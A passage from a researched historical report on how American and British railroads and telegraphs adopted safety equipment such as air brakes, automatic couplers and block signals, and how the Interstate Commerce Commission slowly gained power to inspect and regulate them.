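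Other orders arrived correctly, but railroad workers then mishandled or misread them. At Tennessee Pass, Colorado, an operator holding several orders for one train meant to remove an obsolete one but removed the wrong one. The resulting collision killed two firemen. In December 1919, a crew misread its orders near Onawa, Maine, and 23 people died.

We cannot tell from these accidents how often dispatching failed, since dispatchers also issued many orders without incident. It is also unclear how much safer the telegraph made the railroads overall. Anderson praised it for letting a single track carry traffic that would otherwise have required more track. Companies therefore used part of the benefit to run more trains, which gave dispatchers more meetings between trains to arrange.

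### Shorter hours and the telephone

Anderson had also warned about fatigue. He wrote in 1891 that a dispatcher on a busy line should work no more than eight hours at a time, and that six might be enough where the work was very heavy. Companies remained free to ignore this advice until Congress passed the Hours of Service Act in March 1907, six months before the Canaan collision. The act generally limited dispatchers and operators to nine hours' work in any 24 at offices open day and night, and to thirteen at offices open only in the daytime.

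An office that had covered the day with two men on twelve-hour shifts now needed three. Schwantes, in *Regulating the Telegraph*, finds a larger overall effect, with the act in practice requiring companies to double their number of skilled telegraph operators. They had almost no chance of finding so many, because skilled operators were already scarce and increasingly expensive. Many also belonged to a militant union, the Order of Railroad Telegraphers.

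The large railroads instead moved much of their dispatching to the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell had patented it in 1876, but the railroads had hesitated for years to give up the telegraph. A telephone operator did not need to know Morse code, so companies could hire from a much larger pool of workers. Managers who had been reluctant soon praised the telephone, and some argued that it suited railroads better than the telegraph. They may have been right, but they had an interest in weakening the telegraphers' bargaining position, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the telephone was safer.

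The second change took less time than the first, partly because it could build on it. Forty years passed between Minot's order and the adoption of the Standard Code on 70,000 miles of railroad. Managers' distrust explains some of that delay. But as Isaac Lewis had recognized in 1851, a telegraph line alone was not a workable remedy. Railroads also needed time to devise procedures that would let a crew trust a message from someone they could not see. By 1907 those procedures existed, so a dispatcher could read the same order over a telephone, and the operator could still write it down and repeat it back.

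## Why did railroad safety equipment take decades to spread?

By the 1880s the managers of a large American railroad knew fairly well where its trains were, but brakemen still had to stop freight trains by running along the roofs and turning a wheel on each car. Some fell off, and others hit low bridges. Joining cars was also dangerous. With the common link-and-pin coupler, a man stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into its socket and dropped a pin through it. If he was slow, he could lose fingers or a hand, or be killed.

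McDonald (1993) reports in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that in 1893 one in nine trainmen, the workers who rode and coupled the cars, was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling caused 44 percent of these casualties. Makers of artificial limbs advertised to railroad workers.

Inventors had already devised ways to avoid much of this. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in April 1869, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. It let the engineer apply the brakes on every car by sending compressed air down a pipe, but the brakes could not work if the train broke in two. In his automatic brake of the early 1870s, air pressure in the pipe held the brakes off instead. If the pipe lost pressure, as it did when a train broke apart, a valve on each car applied the brakes using air from the car's own tank, and the train stopped.

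Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. Its two hooked jaws locked when the cars met, and a worker could release them with a lever at the side of the car. To prevent collisions, block signals admitted a train to each section of the line, or block, only when that section was empty. British railways did this with signalmen and telegraph instruments, and by the 1870s American inventors had signals that passing trains operated automatically.

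| Equipment | Workable version | General use in the United States | Federal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes on passenger trains | early 1870s | about 1877 | 1893 act |
| Air brakes on freight trains | 1887 | about 1900 | 1893 act, fully in force in 1900 |
| Automatic couplers | 1873 | about 1900 | 1893 act, fully in force in 1900 |
| Block signals | 1870s or earlier | under a third of the network in 1911 | 1947, on faster lines |

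Air brakes reached passenger trains more than twenty years before they reached most freight trains. In 1889, 95 percent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with less than 8 percent of freight cars (Usselman, 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*).

### The collision at Revere

Even on passenger trains, it often took a disaster to persuade managers to adopt safety equipment. The Eastern Railroad ran north from Boston along the coast, mostly on a single track. In the last week of August 1871 it was running 192 trains a day, forty more than its timetable allowed for. At Everett, just outside Boston, a branch left the main line. A company rule barred outbound trains from entering the branch until any inbound train due had left it.

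On the evening of Saturday, August 26, the inbound train was stuck at Lynn with a broken-down locomotive, so an outbound branch train waited on the main line at Everett. Other trains stopped behind it, including a local train and the express to Portland, Maine. The regular switchman would have moved the branch train out of the way, protected by a flag, but he was ill, and his substitute followed the rule.

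When the line cleared, the local left shortly before the express. The engineer of the express had seen a train turn off onto the branch and thought the main line was empty. The local stopped at Revere with plain red lanterns on its last car. The express was about 800 feet away in the mist, running at 25 to 30 miles an hour, when its engineer noticed the lanterns. His brakemen applied the hand brakes, but the rails were wet and the train was still moving at ten miles an hour when it hit the local. Twenty-nine people died and 57 were injured, according to the state railroad commissioners' report, reproduced in *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station* (Blanchard, 2023).

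The hand brakes nearly stopped the express. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if the brakes slowed the train at a steady rate, it needed only another 100 to 150 feet. *Novel Appliances*, a chapter from Charles Francis Adams's 1879 book on railroad accidents, argues that air brakes would have stopped the express and that reflecting lamps would probably have made the local visible in time. A telegram could also have cleared the jam at Everett by letting the branch trains pass each other elsewhere.

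Other Massachusetts railroads already used these remedies. The Boston and Providence had air brakes, and the Old Colony had used the telegraph since 1857, according to American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere*. The Eastern's superintendent, Jeremiah Prescott, distrusted the telegraph and preferred to give orders in person. Under his system, a freight train once waited about eight hours at Salem for a passenger train that was waiting overnight at Ipswich for the freight. When a conductor complained that hand brakes could not stop a train quickly, Prescott told him to "do the best you can."

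The commissioners blamed lax discipline, a shortage of engines and cars, too much excursion traffic, and the lack of a siding at Everett and a telegraph on the branch. A jury blamed company officers as well as three employees. But railroads largely decided these matters for themselves. The state commissioners could recommend changes but not order them, and Congress would not require power brakes for another 22 years.

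The collision cost the company more than half a million dollars. The company brought in a new general manager, who introduced dispatching by telegraph. A year after the collision, Massachusetts railroads had air brakes on 415 cars. Two years later they had them on 997, and by 1877 the commissioners described the brake as generally adopted.

Adams, who had led the investigation as a commissioner, reported that the state's railroads carried 230 million passengers over the next seven years and that only two died from causes beyond their control. He attributed this record mostly to Revere. His count ends just before a wreck at Wollaston killed nineteen people in 1878, so it somewhat overstates the improvement. Even with those deaths included, a passenger's risk of death from such causes was only about one in eleven million.

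### Why a worker's death cost so little

Even half a million dollars may have been too weak an incentive to protect passengers. William Galt, a member of a British royal commission on railway accidents, argued in 1877 that self-interest had failed to make railways safe. A company that did not buy safety equipment in effect insured its own passengers. It saved the cost of the equipment every year and paid damages after an occasional accident, and Galt believed the savings were far larger than the damages.

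Railroads paid little when their workers were hurt or killed. As Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, courts usually rejected an injured worker's claim if he had accepted the risk, was partly at fault, or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of workers' deaths led to any compensation, and that the average payment was about half a year's pay. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200.

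No company would have bought a new coupler to save what coupling deaths cost in 1893, about seven cents per vehicle. McChord (1913), in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, counted 433 such deaths among all railroad employees that year, when the companies had 1.3 million cars and locomotives. At $200 each, those deaths would have cost the whole industry about $87,000. The Revere crash alone had cost more than five times that total. The estimate for coupling deaths leaves out injuries, and many companies also paid for hospital plans or found other jobs for injured men.

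### Equipment that needed to be on every car

A passenger train usually stayed on its own company's line, but freight cars went wherever their loads were going. If a company put air brakes on its freight cars, those cars might soon be in another company's train, behind a locomotive that could not operate the brakes. Meanwhile, its own locomotives would be pulling other companies' cars that had no air brakes.

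A simple model shows how much this reduced the value of adopting early. Suppose crews assemble thirty-car trains without regard to equipment. A coupling is automatic only if both cars have the right coupler. Air brakes work only on the unbroken run of equipped cars behind the locomotive, because a car without the pipe cuts off the air to everything behind it. If *p* is the share of cars with the equipment:

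share of couplings that are automatic = *p*²

average number of cars with working air brakes = *p* + *p*² + ... + *p*³⁰

| Cars with the equipment | Automatic couplings | Cars with working air brakes, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 56% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 81% | 8.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 30 |

With half the cars equipped, the industry has paid half the cost but has working brakes on an average of only one car per train. Most of the benefit comes from equipping the last tenth of the cars. Crews could get more working brakes by moving the equipped cars to the front, but this took time and required more coupling.

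The early adopters Usselman describes fit this model. The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific were among the first to put air brakes on freight trains. Western companies had steep mountain lines, where runaway trains were a serious danger, and common ownership made it easier for them to act together. By 1891 at least three-quarters of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes.

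Part of the delay for the rest of the industry was technical. The Master Car Builders' Association, which set common standards for railroad cars, tested brakes on long freight trains in 1886 and 1887. In the first trials, the front cars braked well before the drop in air pressure reached the rear, so the rear cars ran into them with violent shocks. By late 1887 Westinghouse had enlarged the pipe and changed the valves so that each car released air itself and the brakes acted almost together. The association also chose Janney's type of coupler as its standard in the late 1880s.

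A good freight brake was not available as early as 1869. But the association had been discussing brakes since the 1870s, and Westinghouse could not sell many for freight cars until the railroad companies had a way to agree on one design. The economist Albert Fishlow suggested that the companies were rational to wait, because air brakes raised productivity less than improvements such as steel rails. Usselman replies that managers did not know this at the time. In the 1880s they were still arguing about whether faster freight trains would save money.

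### The Safety Appliance Act

Several states tried to settle the coupler question by law. McChord, a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, thought they had made matters worse. The state laws led railroads to adopt different types of coupler, and cars with different types then ended up in the same trains. The commission began pressing for a national standard in 1889 and published its first accident statistics around the same time. According to McDonald, almost everyone involved agreed by 1891, eighteen years after Janney's patent, that something had to be done.

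Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893. By January 1, 1898, railroads had to use automatic couplers and have power brakes on enough cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen. The act also required handholds on cars and let railroads refuse other companies' cars that did not comply. Each violation carried a $100 fine. An injured worker no longer lost his claim just because he had kept working with equipment he knew was illegal, which reduced one of the legal advantages that had made accidents cheap for railroads.

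Many railroads said the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to buy the brakes. The commission extended the deadline twice, finally to August 1, 1900. The requirement for a "sufficient" number of braked cars was also too vague to enforce, so from 1903 at least half the cars in each train had to have working power brakes. By 1910 the minimum was 85 percent.

The casualty figures that McDonald reprints, together with the number of trainmen, give these rates for coupling accidents:

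| Year | Trainmen | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent, but the equipment did not cause all of the decline. The largest drop in deaths came in 1894, when most cars still had the old couplers but the depression had reduced traffic. The fall in injuries from 1897 to 1902 is better evidence that the couplers helped, because it continued as business recovered and the deadline took effect. Deaths had risen again by 1904. More complete reporting might explain some of that year's rise in injuries, but it is a weaker explanation for the rise in deaths, because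 deaths were harder to overlook.

According to McChord's figures, coupling deaths fell from 333 per million cars and locomotives in 1893 to 87 in 1911, when every car had an automatic coupler. The rate fell even though the railroads were moving almost three times as much freight by 1911.

Railroads also had to keep the equipment working after they installed it. The commission appointed its first inspector of safety appliances in 1899. In 1904 its inspectors found defects in 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined, and by 1911 that had fallen to 45.

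Usselman credits the companies more than McChord does, since most of them equipped their freight trains only after learning to coordinate across the industry. Aldrich agrees that they began installing the new brakes and couplers after 1888, before any federal law, because the equipment promised higher productivity as well as safety. But in 1893 only about 23 percent of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers. If crews had mixed equipped and unequipped vehicles at random, about one coupling in twenty would have been automatic. The companies made a common standard possible, and the act then assured each of them that the others would have to pay for it too. Without a deadline, the last and most valuable part of the change would probably have taken much longer.

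### Inspection in Britain

Britain had railway inspectors from 1840, half a century before the American act. They investigated accidents and published reports in which they urged companies to adopt block working and better brakes. Many companies did, but for almost fifty years the inspectors could not compel the rest.

On June 12, 1889, a crowded Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided it to take the front part over the summit first. The train had continuous brakes, which worked on all its carriages, but they were not automatic, so uncoupling the rear carriages released their brakes. Those carriages rolled back down the hill into the following train, which had been allowed to start after a fixed interval of time. About eighty people died, many of them children. Automatic brakes would have held the carriages, and block working would have kept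 the second train off the hill. Within three months Parliament passed an act that made both compulsory for passenger traffic.

British law therefore required good brakes on passenger trains no sooner than American companies did. Working on a British railway was still much safer than working on an American one, as Aldrich's figures show.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen per year | Britain, 1889 | United States, about 1890 | Britain, 1901 | United States, 1901 |
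|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 0.94 | 1.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| All causes | 4.26 | 8.52 | 2.21 | 7.35 |

American railroads had nearly caught up with Britain on coupling by 1901, but their trainmen went from twice as likely to die at work as British trainmen to more than three times as likely. Aldrich attributes the general difference in risk to long distances, thin traffic and high wages, which led American companies to build cheap lines with few signals and to carry mostly freight. The new couplers and brakes did not change these conditions.

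Britain also achieved its low rate of coupling accidents without automatic couplers. According to the International Labour Organization, people still disputed whether other countries should follow the American example, mainly because they lacked good statistics.

Congress passed more safety rules after 1900, but Aldrich thinks they had little combined effect because they dealt with minor risks. He gives more weight to a 1908 law that made it easier for railroad workers to sue and raised the cost of a death to an employer from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Large railroads set up safety departments and committees, and death rates among their employees fell steadily after 1910.

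### What accident investigators added

Companies also had reasons to hide what had gone wrong. From 1901 a federal law required railroads to report every collision and derailment each month, under oath. McChord found that officials often left out essential facts because they feared lawsuits, and that some companies seemed to have a policy of saying as little as possible. In 1910 Congress gave the commission power to investigate serious accidents itself, summon witnesses and demand documents.

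Its inspectors began work in June 1911 and had investigated 85 accidents by the time McChord described the results. Of 47 collisions, 23 involved failures in the system of train orders and timetables, such as a dispatcher's wrong order or a crew's misread watch. The monthly reports had already shown that such mistakes were common, but questioning witnesses showed how managers had contributed to them. After one head-on collision, a trainmaster testified that he had known crews habitually broke the rule about which of two locomotives should control the air brakes. McChord concluded that many managers enforced safety rules only after a disaster. Other investigations found that the standard test for new rails could not detect dangerous flaws inside the metal.

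McChord was describing his own agency's work and had no figures to show that the investigations had reduced accidents. He expected "merciless publicity" to drive out bad practices, but publicity did not persuade Congress to require block signals. The commission had recommended requiring them in 1903, and bills to do so were before every session of Congress from 1905. Companies voluntarily extended the signals from 48,743 miles of line in 1906 to 76,410 in 1911, but collisions and derailments still killed 4,163 people between 1907 and 1911.

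An engineer could miss or ignore a block signal, so the commission's experts also favored devices that would stop a train automatically if it passed a danger signal. In 1922 the commission ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train control on some of their busy lines. Congress gave the commission general authority over signals in 1937, and in 1947 the commission ordered block signals wherever passenger trains ran at sixty miles an hour or more.

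## How long did governments take to oversee railroads and telegraphs?

The founding date of an agency is a poor guide to when public oversight began. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, mainly because of complaints about freight rates, but took nineteen years to give it clear power to set a rate. The commission ordered block signals on fast passenger lines in 1947, sixty years after its founding. A regulator needs the power to obtain records and testimony, so that it can see what a company is doing, and the power to make the company change. Legislatures tended to grant the power to investigate well before the power to compel change.

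### Publicity in Massachusetts

Massachusetts created a railroad commission in 1869. Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls it the first expert commission of its kind, because its staff could analyze railroads with the industry's own statistics and accounting. Charles Francis Adams, its best-known member, relied on publicity. The commissioners investigated problems, published their findings and recommended remedies, and Adams expected most companies to give way rather than defend a bad practice in public.

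Public pressure worked fairly well after the Revere collision of 1871. An investigation found that the Eastern Railroad had "broken no existing law", so a commission that could only enforce statutes would have had nothing to enforce. Public anger still helped to put air brakes on Massachusetts passenger trains within six years. But the people who read about Revere rode passenger trains, and they had less reason to care about the brakemen on freight trains, most of which still had hand brakes in 1889.

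Publicity was also less useful against unfair prices than against collisions, because newspaper readers had no way of knowing whether 25 cents was too much to charge for carrying a hundred pounds of grain to New York.

### Rate laws in the Midwest

Much of a railroad's cost is the same whether it runs ten trains a day or twenty, so almost any extra traffic helped pay for the track. Companies therefore cut rates sharply on routes with competitors and charged more in towns with only one railroad. In one Illinois case, the Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria to New York and 25 cents from Gilman, although Gilman was 86 miles closer.

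Gordon writes in *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* that American railroads had operated "essentially unregulated" until the 1870s. Legislatures, especially in the Midwest, then began to set maximum rates through the Granger laws, named after the Grange, a farmers' organization that supported them. These laws gave states a power that Massachusetts lacked, the power to compel, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1877. But a legislature that met for a few months a year had little idea what rate was reasonable for a particular railroad. Caputo points out that if it set local rates too low, the company could make up the money on interstate traffic. If it set them too high, the company could overcharge local customers and use the proceeds to compete elsewhere. Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had repealed their laws by 1878.

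The Supreme Court's 1886 Wabash decision ended most of the state regulation that remained. The Court held that a trip from Illinois to New York was interstate commerce, so Illinois could not regulate the rate even for the part of the trip inside its borders. Only Congress could regulate such rates, and it had not yet done so.

### A commission without power over rates

A Senate committee under Shelby Cullom held hearings and called for federal regulation, and the Interstate Commerce Act became law in February 1887. The act required "reasonable and just" rates. It banned secret discounts (rebates) and pooling, in which competing railroads shared out traffic or revenue. It also restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. The act created a commission to administer these rules. Its five members served fixed terms and could demand testimony and company books.

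The commission could get only some of the information it needed. In 1892 the Supreme Court allowed a Chicago grain merchant, Charles Counselman, to refuse to tell a grand jury whether railroads had given him rebates, because his answers might incriminate him. Congress responded by granting witnesses immunity, which the Court upheld in 1896.

The commission's power to enforce its orders was even weaker. A railroad could ignore an order until the commission persuaded a court to enforce it. Then, in 1897, the Supreme Court ruled that setting future rates was a legislative power, which Congress had not explicitly given to the commission. If a railroad charged 40 cents and the commission found this unreasonable, the commission could order it to stop charging 40 cents, but could not order it to charge 30. The railroad could switch to 39, and the customer would have to complain again. In a second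 case that year, the Court held that competition could justify charging more for a shorter trip, which made the restriction on such charges mostly ineffective.

These decisions reduced the commission to what the historian Thomas McCraw, quoted by Caputo, called "a mere collector of data". The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* likewise judges the 1887 law not very effective, but counts the annual reports among its most successful provisions. The commission's accident statistics helped make the case for the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, though the data did not directly help a farmer in Gilman.

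The Hepburn Act of 1906 restored the commission's authority by letting it set maximum rates after a complaint. Its orders could take effect in as little as thirty days, and a railroad that objected had to go to court to stop them. Previously, the commission had to go to court to enforce its orders. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the commission suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, and revived the restriction on short-trip rates.

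### How uniform accounts exposed hidden payments

The Hepburn Act also made the commission's power to obtain information from companies much more useful by letting it prescribe uniform accounts, with set headings under which every company had to record its income and spending.

An invented example shows why this mattered. A merchant ships 10,000 tons of grain a year at a railroad's published rate of 30 cents per hundred pounds, and pays $60,000. The railroad secretly refunds 5 cents per hundred pounds, or $10,000, which lets him undersell every other merchant in town. Its bookkeeper records the $60,000 as revenue and the $10,000 as compensation for damaged freight. The books balance and the profit is correct, so an investor reading them would notice nothing wrong.

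Uniform accounts make the payment much harder to hide:

1. The commission defines each heading. The one for damaged freight may contain only payments for lost or damaged goods, with a document for each that names the recipient and the shipment. There is no heading for secret discounts, so the bookkeeper must either reveal this one or make a false entry.
2. Every railroad reports its yearly totals under the same headings. Similar companies pay damage claims equal to about 1 percent of their freight revenue. This one has freight revenue of $1 million and claims of $20,000, or 2 percent. When each company chose its own headings, one might have counted such claims as legal expenses and another might have subtracted them from revenue, so the comparison would have meant little.
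3. A government examiner visits and asks for the documents behind the $20,000. Half of the money went to a single grain merchant.
4. The examiner compares the payments with the merchant's shipments. Each month he received exactly 5 cents for every hundred pounds he shipped. Accidental damage would not be so regular, and the station agents reported none.
5. The examiner asks for any agreement with the merchant. The company cannot lawfully keep it in a private ledger, because the act prohibits any accounts, records or memoranda other than those the commission prescribes.

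McCallum's clerks on the Erie had used a similar method to find missing freight cars, comparing reports from people who had handled the same car. Unlike the clerks, the examiner does not work for the railroad.

The second step would not reveal rebates if every railroad hid them under damaged freight, because 2 percent would then look normal. The commission also could not determine a reasonable rate from the accounts alone, although they gave it better figures to argue from.

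Steamship companies on the Great Lakes, which shared some traffic with railroads, challenged the accounting rules in court. The White Star Line, which also ran two amusement parks, earned less than 1 percent of its revenue from this traffic. It objected to reporting on its whole business because of such a small part. A lower court agreed that the commission could ask only about the shared traffic.

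The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1912. A single ship and crew might carry local passengers, interstate freight and freight for a railroad on the same trip, so nobody could sensibly divide up the expenses. The Court also reasoned that the commission could not police favoritism if companies could conceal "forbidden practices in accounts which it is not permitted to see". If the parks' accounts were private, for instance, the White Star Line could record some of the parks' costs as shipping costs, making its shipping rates look too low. The Court rejected the companies' argument that the rules regulated business outside the commission's jurisdiction, replying that "the requiring of information concerning a business is not regulation of that business."

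Britain required uniform railway accounts in 1911, after an official committee recommended that each heading mean the same thing for every company. Britain had had railway inspectors for 71 years by then, but they investigated accidents rather than prices.

| Year | Change | Power to see | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | Massachusetts commission | Investigations and statistics | Recommendations only |
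| 1870s | Midwestern rate laws | Varied by state | Maximum rates |
| 1886 | Wabash decision | Unchanged | States lose interstate rates |
| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | Annual reports, testimony, company books | Orders that only a court could enforce |
| 1897 | Supreme Court rulings | Unchanged | No control of future rates |
| 1906 | Hepburn Act | Uniform accounts, with no others allowed | Maximum rates |
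| 1910 | Mann-Elkins Act | Extended to telegraphs and telephones | Suspension of railroad rate increases |
| 1912 | Supreme Court ruling on accounts | Covers a company's whole business | Unchanged |

American railroads had been in wide use since the mid-1830s, so the national government took about fifty years to begin overseeing their rates and about seventy to do so effectively. Railroad managers had learned to control their own trains by the 1850s. The delay in public oversight mostly hurt customers who paid unfair rates and merchants whose competitors received rebates.

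### Who could check the commission?

Once the commission could set rates, someone had to make sure it set them well. Caputo argues that this problem runs through the history of American regulation, and calls it the "capability-accountability trap". Capability is a government's ability to process information and act on the scale a problem requires. Accountability means the government stays within the law and answers to the public. A complicated technology requires expert regulators, but the more expert they become, the harder their work is for courts, legislators and voters to follow.

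If the commissioners misjudged a market and set a harmful rate, shippers had little recourse. Judges could not evaluate the economic analysis, Congress could not review individual rates, and voters could not remove a commissioner. In 1910 the Supreme Court declined to review the wisdom of the commission's orders unless they were so arbitrary as to be invalid. In 1913 it let judges check whether the commission had held a proper hearing and had enough evidence in its written record. A bad decision could therefore stand if the commission had followed the right procedure, but it would leave a record that critics could use.

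According to Caputo, later reforms added more procedures of this kind, until the procedures made government hard to understand. Changing one number in the federal limit on fine airborne particles recently took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

The trap describes the commission better after 1906 than before. In the 1890s the commission was ineffective because its legal authority was in doubt and its orders depended on the courts, not because outsiders found its reasoning too technical. Uniform accounts also complicate the idea of a trade-off. They made the commission more capable, but shippers and members of Congress could use the comparable figures it published to question its decisions. Caputo would reply that interpreting the figures still took expertise, which is true, but shippers' associations could hire accountants to do it.

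### Farmers, shippers and the charge of capture

Caputo argues mainly that governments created expert agencies because railroads had become too complicated for legislatures and courts. The need for oversight did grow as the country's track expanded from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890. But need alone cannot explain the timing, since the commission lost most of its power in 1897, when there was more railroad traffic to regulate than ever.

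Politics explains the timing better. Caputo acknowledges that the commission emerged from the Granger laws, conflict within the parties and decades of organizing by farmers. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* credits the Farmers' Alliance and says that Congress, though unsure what the act would do, gave in to public sentiment and group pressure. That may be why some provisions promoted competition and others penalized it. By 1906 the reformers had a president, Theodore Roosevelt, willing to fight for stronger regulation.

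A more cynical explanation is that the railroads wanted regulation themselves. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that railroad managers supported federal control because their own agreements to hold rates up kept breaking down. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal."

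Olney's letter is good evidence that some railroad men found a weak commission useful, but not that they controlled it. The railroads repeatedly defeated the commission in court, which they would not have needed to do if they had captured it. The 1887 act also banned pooling, which many of them wanted to keep, and in 1911 the strengthened commission refused the large rate increases that railroads in the East and West had requested. The charge of capture fits later decades better. In 1935, for example, Congress put interstate trucking under the same commission, with the railroads' support, which restricted their most dangerous new competitor.

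*Escaping the Periphery* (Maggor, 2024) disputes the common assumption that American railroads were barely regulated. It argues that rate regulation worked as industrial policy, controlling prices in the country's leading industry to help manufacturing develop in the West. If so, regulators had more influence before 1906 than their defeats in court suggest. But changing what railroads charged would not show that regulators could see what the companies were doing or reliably correct it.

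### The telegraph without a regulator

The federal government paid $30,000 to build the first American telegraph line, between Washington and Baltimore, and owned it. History of Computer Communications reports that the line, demonstrated in May 1844, opened for business in April 1845 and earned $193.56 in its first three months, against expenses of $1,859.05. The postmaster general still wanted the government to keep it. Broadband Breakfast recounts that he told Congress in 1846 that such a powerful instrument was not safe in private hands "uncontrolled by law". Congress would not pay to extend the line, and the government leased it to a private operator in 1847.

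At first, competition seemed to make regulation unnecessary. By 1851 there were 75 telegraph companies, and new competitors had cut prices by more than half on some routes. But long-distance messages often crossed several companies' wires, and when a message was lost or garbled, none of them took responsibility. Mergers solved that problem and created a monopoly. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two large competitors, which gave it more than 90 percent of the market, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*.

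Congress passed a telegraph act in July 1866. It let companies build along public roads and over public land if they gave priority to government messages. It also let the government buy any such company's lines after five years, at a price set by five appraisers, with two to be chosen by the government, two by the company and the fifth by those four. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, considers the debate in Congress a bold response to a monopoly larger than any the country had seen, while conceding that the act is easy to dismiss as a weak compromise. Wolff adds that by accepting the act's terms, Western Union acknowledged the federal government's interest in the public purpose of the telegraph.

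The government never used the option. Reformers introduced more than seventy bills to establish a government telegraph service between 1866 and 1890 (Hochfelder 2002, *Constructing an Industrial Divide*), and all of them failed. Nonnenmacher attributes much of this to Western Union's lobbyists. The company also had a respectable case, since its average price per message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900 and its traffic grew almost elevenfold. But 30 to 40 percent of its revenue was profit, which suggests that a regulator could have lowered prices further.

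Britain bought out its private telegraph companies and put the service under the Post Office in 1870, 26 years after Morse's demonstration and 40 years before an American regulator had authority over telegraph rates. In *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement in Great Britain and the United States* (2000), Hochfelder judges the results mixed. The British got a cheap and accessible service, but it soon ran large deficits and held back the telephone industry. It probably held back the telephone partly because a government that owns the telegraph loses money when customers switch to telephones. Nationalization also left open who would oversee the Post Office, which was now both the operator and part of the government.

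Hochfelder finds that American reformers, by threatening to follow the British example, pressured Western Union into providing better service. This gave the public some influence, but it gave customers no right to inspect the company's books or challenge a price.

### Federal jurisdiction at last

The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over interstate telegraph and telephone rates. Members of Congress added this provision on the floor to a railroad bill whose hearings had not discussed communications.

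The commission treated communications as an afterthought too. It had no separate department for them and spread the work among its railroad staff. Herring and Gross (1936) report in *Telecommunications* that in 24 years it decided about eight cases on telegraph rates, two on cables and four on telephones, and never comprehensively reviewed any of the three. It upheld the company's actions in five of the telegraph cases. It also could not suspend a new telegraph rate while it investigated, although it could suspend railroad rates, so customers had to pay a disputed telegraph rate until the commission ruled against it.

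The commission made more progress in collecting information. It prescribed uniform accounts for telegraph and telephone companies early on, but some harder tasks took years. In 1920 Congress told it to decide how quickly telephone companies should write off the value of their equipment, which affects how profitable they appear. The commission did not settle the principles until 1933, and a year later it had not finished setting the percentages or valuing Western Union's property.

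When the commission tried, it could make telegraph companies more accountable for their mistakes, as a 1921 case shows. The companies sold "repeated" messages, which the receiving office sent back for checking, much as railroad operators read back train orders. A repeated message cost half as much again as an ordinary one, but if Western Union made a mistake in it, the company owed the customer at most $50. For a mistake in an ordinary message, it owed only the price of the telegram. The commission noted that these limits had hardly changed since the companies first set them, although transmission had become much more accurate. One company's records showed one error in every 25,000 to 30,000 messages. The commission raised the limits to $5,000 for a repeated message and $500 for an ordinary one, which gave the companies a stronger reason to transmit messages correctly.

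State regulators could not fill the gap. Most states had given a commission authority over telegraphs by the 1930s, but only about a quarter of Western Union's traffic stayed within a single state. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission, which took over the regulation of interstate telegraphs and telephones and did not also have to regulate railroads.

### Too late to matter?

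Nonnenmacher's figures do not support the idea that the telegraph was already obsolete when Americans regulated it in 1910, although the telephone eventually replaced it.

| Year | Telegraph messages (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1890 | 56 |
| 1910 | 75 |
| 1920 | 156 |
| 1930 | 212 |
| 1940 | 192 |
| 1945 | 236 |
| 1970 | 70 |

The figures up to 1910 cover only Western Union, so they exaggerate the growth over the following decade. Even so, telegraph traffic kept growing until about 1930 and did not peak until 1945. Long-distance telephone calls were still much more expensive than telegrams. In 1919, a three-minute call from New York to Chicago cost $4.65, compared with 60 cents for a ten-word telegram.

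The conclusion is closer to the truth for 1934, when the telegraph finally got a regulator with time for it. By 1945 Americans were making about 4.9 million long-distance calls a day and sending about 650,000 telegrams. The government had failed for half a century to restrain Western Union, and Hochfelder describes how regulators then spent decades trying to keep the company in business as the only competitor to AT&T, the telephone monopoly.

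Congress, by contrast, gave the commission real power over railroad rates in 1906, when the network was still growing and trucks were not yet serious competition. For a decade or more, the commission had the information and authority to regulate an industry that most shippers could not avoid using. But two-thirds of the network already existed by 1890, and the towns along it had grown or stagnated under rates that no federal regulator could control.

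## How did large companies learn to monitor work their owners could not watch?

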